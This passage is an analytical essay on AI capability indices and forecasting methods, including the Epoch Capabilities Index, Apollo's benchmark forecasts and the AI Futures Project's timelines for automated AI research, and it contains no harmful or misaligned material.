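Epoch lets the available benchmarks determine what counts as general capability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead uses a human standard, defining artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence that arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

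The resulting score gives 10% to each of ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months, or about 12 points a year. Scores were very uneven across abilities. In mathematics, GPT-4 earned 4 of 10 points and GPT-5 earned all 10, but neither earned any for storing long-term memories. An index made of ordinary benchmarks could miss this weakness entirely, because most don't require a model to remember anything from one question to the next.

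Equal weights are simple, but the theory doesn't require them. The essay on the y-axis points out that there is no correct answer to how much mathematics should count against verbal ability, for people or for AI. The choice has a large effect on the rate:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% | 12 points |
| Mathematics 20%, memory storage 0% | 31% | 67% | 15 points |
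| Mathematics 0%, memory storage 20% | 23% | 47% | 10 points |

An average also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90%, although it might be unable to learn a job over several weeks as a new employee does. Whether that system is 90% of the way to general intelligence depends on how much the missing ability matters, which the score doesn't measure.

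Another problem is that the domains come from psychology. Psychologists grouped human abilities by studying which ones go together in people, and different ones may go together in AI. A person who can prove difficult theorems can usually also keep track of which boxes they have opened, but some of the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested struggled to do this from an image.

Each domain has a maximum score, which limits how well the overall score measures growth. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, so no later model can gain points there, even though GPT-6 Astra set a new record on Epoch's mathematics index a year later. From GPT-5 onwards, the growth rate can reflect progress only in the other nine domains.

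## Predicting milestone dates from index trends

People who ask how fast AI improves often want to know when it will be able to do a particular job, such as software engineering. To answer from an index, a forecaster extends the index's trend to a future date and then estimates what a model with that score could do. The first step can go wrong because it assumes that the trend continues, and the second because it assumes a link between scores and abilities that nobody has observed at scores that high.

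### A forecast for October 2028

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their frontier trend of 0.55 units a year by three years, which gave a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, or roughly 192 ECI points. They then used their formula for METR's time horizon to convert this capability into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

It isn't clear whether the published figure of 17 weeks counts only working hours or every hour of the week. At a capability score of 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 full weeks of 168 hours. At 4.5 units it gives almost 17 full weeks, so the published figure probably counts every hour and comes from a less rounded score. If so, it equals about 70 working weeks. An increase of 0.1 units, which is less than a fifth of a year's progress, lengthens the horizon by 45%.

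The interval is probably too narrow. Its upper end is 11.5 times its lower end, almost exactly the spread that uncertainty in the yearly gain alone would produce over three years. So the interval seems to leave out any error in the formula, even though 1,900 hours is more than 600 times the horizon the formula gives for GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Growth in training computation might slow, which would slow capability growth too. AI might also contribute to AI research and speed progress up. As a hard test, they made the same kind of forecast as if it were September 2024. It slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived.

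The size of such an error depends on where the trend line starts. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, a line through the five record scores from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by only 2.3 points a year. Extended to August 2025, the line gives a top score of about 131, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month.

So far, the 2028 forecast looks too low. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about seven months ahead of the line that leads to 4.4 units.

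### From release dates to agent scores

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, forecast scores on named benchmarks, so other people can check its forecasts more easily. Its *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, either an Arena rating or the first principal component of many benchmark scores, and then used that to predict the benchmark score.

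Apollo tested the methods on past results from 38 models and six benchmarks. Partly because the data were easy to get, it chose to predict Arena ratings from release dates with a straight line, and benchmark scores from Arena ratings with an S-curve. It made separate forecasts for a basic agent program and for agents whose developers had tuned the tools and prompts to get the best results:

| Benchmark | Agent | Forecast for January 2026 | Threshold and forecast date | 95% interval for the date |
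|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | basic | 54% | 90% in January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | tuned | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | basic | 55% | 90% in June 2027 | – |
| Cybench | tuned | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | basic | 0.73 | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning, and a score of 1.0 matches human experts.

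Results in Stanford's 2026 AI Index show that at least two of these forecasts were too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the best model solved 76.8% of the problems with one standard agent program, while Apollo had forecast 54% for a basic agent. Apollo's curve doesn't reach 76.8% until around January 2027. On Cybench, the best score in early 2026 was 93%, above even the tuned forecast of 66%, and it came about a year earlier than Apollo's curve predicted. Models therefore passed 90% no later than about the start of Apollo's 95% interval.

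Stanford's report has no results for tuned agents on SWE-bench Verified or for RE-Bench, so those forecasts are harder to judge.

Apollo had warned that nearly all its data came from models without reasoning, and some of its researchers already thought the forecasts were too conservative. The error could lie in either step, but Arena's text ratings have become poor predictors of agent performance. A forecast based on them would predict no gain from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, even though Fable 5.2 scores much higher on Arena's coding tasks.

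### Checking the ECI trend against November 2026

The ECI trend allows a similar check over 15 months. GPT-5 scored 150 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026:

| Yearly rate | Predicted frontier | Reported score | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 167.6 | 174 | 6.4 points |
| 15.5 points | 169.5 | 174 | 4.5 points |

The frontier would have had to rise by 19 points a year to reach 174. According to the formula of Ho and colleagues, a miss of 6.4 points corresponds to a time horizon 2.7 times as long as predicted.

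Epoch published the 14-point rate in September 2026, but a forecaster could have found it much earlier. A line through the six reasoning models that set records up to GPT-5 also rises by 14 points a year, at least in the September 2026 version of their scores.

Both scores in the comparison come from the same version of the index. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 to 150 in every refit, so the 24-point gap comes entirely from the November scores. The yearly rates come from older versions, in which the newest models often scored lower than they do now. The news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro when Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026. By September, Epoch had revised them to 162.5 and 161.7. Fable 5's revision alone raises the growth rate between GPT-5 and Fable 5 from 13.1 to 14.9 points a year.

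*The Epoch Brief* of 23 October already had GPT-6 Astra above Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, so the switch to a Bayesian method doesn't fully explain Astra's rise from 166 to 169. If Fable 5.2, like Astra, would have scored 2 or 3 points lower in the September vintage, revisions would account for up to half of the 6.4-point miss.

The size of the miss also depends on the date of the check. On 8 November the record was Astra's 169, about one point above the trend. A day later the record was more than 6 points above it. Checks made just after a new record will tend to find the trend too low. The miss is evidence that the straight line ran somewhat low in late 2026, but it could reflect a lasting acceleration, one unusually strong model or an overestimated score.

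Some forecasters had expected scores above the straight-line trend. In April 2026, traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, put a 73% probability on a score of 170 or more in the market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* They thought 170 to 175 was the most likely range, at 28%. Epoch's later trend line gives 169.9 for the end of the year. The market uses Epoch's latest scores at that date, so traders were also betting on revisions to the scores.

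Other forecasts were too cautious. In mid-January 2026, a METR researcher made forecasts about software engineering. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the same researcher called them much too conservative, with ten months of the forecast period left.

### How the choice of curve moves the date

Small differences between curves grow quickly once a forecast leaves the data. Suppose a forecaster uses only three values of the ECI frontier: 143 in December 2024, 155 in December 2025 and 174 in December 2026. Four of the curve types that Epoch AI compared in April pass through these values or within about two points of them. In the table, t is the number of years since December 2024:

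| Curve | Formula | Reaches 200 | Reaches 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 141.8 + 15.5t | September 2028 | December 2031 |
| Broken line | 19 points a year from December 2025 | April 2028 | December 2030 |
| Exponential | 122.4 + 20.6 × 1.583^t | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| Hyperbolic | 89.9 + 288.5 / (5.43 − t) | October 2027 | July 2028 |

The predicted dates for reaching a score of 200 differ by 11 months, and those for 250 by more than three years. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite in May 2030, but lowering the last score from 174 to 172 would move that date to October 2031. Epoch's tests on past data did not identify a single best accelerating curve, so choosing one is largely a judgement about what will drive progress.

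Some curves level off and may never reach a given threshold. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. METR's original study had put that point far in the future. Later measurements give little support to Ge and colleagues' conclusion. METR's time horizon estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in less than three months, although the 12-hour figure is very uncertain.

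The same problem affects much more detailed models. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a forecasting model with 33 parameters. One of them determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter alone could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

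### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly by lowering the required time horizon from three years to one. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the lower requirement moves the forecast seven months earlier without any change in how fast AI improves.

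By August the group was also using the ECI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set their model's current ECI to 161 and its growth to 15 points a year. The model assumes that ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. They found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They extrapolated this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

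Even the relationship between index scores and revenue may not last. If the index rises 15 points a year, the relationship implies that revenue grows tenfold each year, but Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold instead. Revenue would take two years to rise a hundredfold at tenfold annual growth, and more than two and a half years at sixfold.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved to a more ambitious milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters expected this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, mainly because they calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in their most aggressive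 forecast, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

They reached their dates in several ways:

| What the method extrapolates | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
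| Productivity gains reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| Full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method allows the value of an ECI point to rise over time. Lifland and colleagues inferred that each extra point had recently begun to speed up research by a larger factor than before, and assumed that this factor would keep rising at the same rate. The later date relies on staff reports of how much AI had already helped, while the earlier one assumes that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. The five-month difference therefore comes from different assumptions about AI's past contribution, which nobody measured well, rather than from different forecasts of the ECI.

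*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could make progress faster than any of these trends. As ECI rises, AI can do more research work, which increases the total research effort and raises ECI further. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately support the idea that the loop would then speed itself up.

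### What score would an automated researcher have?

Nobody has shown that any ECI value corresponds to an automated researcher. Epoch AI says an ECI value on its own is "an abstract number". The index's equation can convert a value into expected benchmark scores, but a company deciding whether to replace its researchers would also care about speed and price, which the index leaves out.

Other measures have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* argues that forecasters have to rely on "vibes" to estimate how much effective compute it would take to match the world's best AI researchers. It proposes instead tracking the tasks that make up AI research, much as O\*NET, a US government database, lists the tasks in each occupation.

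*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, puts people on the same scale as AI models to supply a threshold. It treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. It estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, because people easily solve some puzzles that AI models fail, while models beat most people on science questions. If recent trends continue, AI will match an expert at abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass the best human performers by mid-2028, and it will pass committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027.

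These dates depend on very little data, since only 6% of the possible scores exist. In six of the ten runs of the calculation, AI had already overtaken the average person on abstract puzzles, but in the other four it hadn't, and both solutions fit the scores equally well.

Even a well-measured human score may not mark the milestone people care about. Every model since 2023 has scored above the human groups on the scientific axis, yet those models could not replace scientists. According to the analysis, they score this high mainly because the science benchmarks reward wide recall.

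The AI Futures Project accepts much of the objection. Its August update admits that no one knows which time horizon would indicate an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. For that reason it prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

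months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Estimates | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
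| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |

The formula supports the group's claim that the threshold is less of a problem for uplift than for time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. The current value of uplift adds more uncertainty, because the survey estimate and the lower bound give dates more than two and a half years apart.

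Kokotajlo also found it reassuring that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. The agreement offers limited reassurance because he guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the group admits that its members may have chosen values that fitted their existing views. The group has also erred in both directions. In August it judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and three months later it concluded from METR's findings that its forecasts had been too slow.

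Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's study concerns only how far AI can automate AI research. Extending that automation to every other kind of expert work may require slow-to-collect data from other fields. He is undecided about how serious that bottleneck is, but he sees nothing in METR's evidence that should change the mind of someone who expects it to hold AI back.
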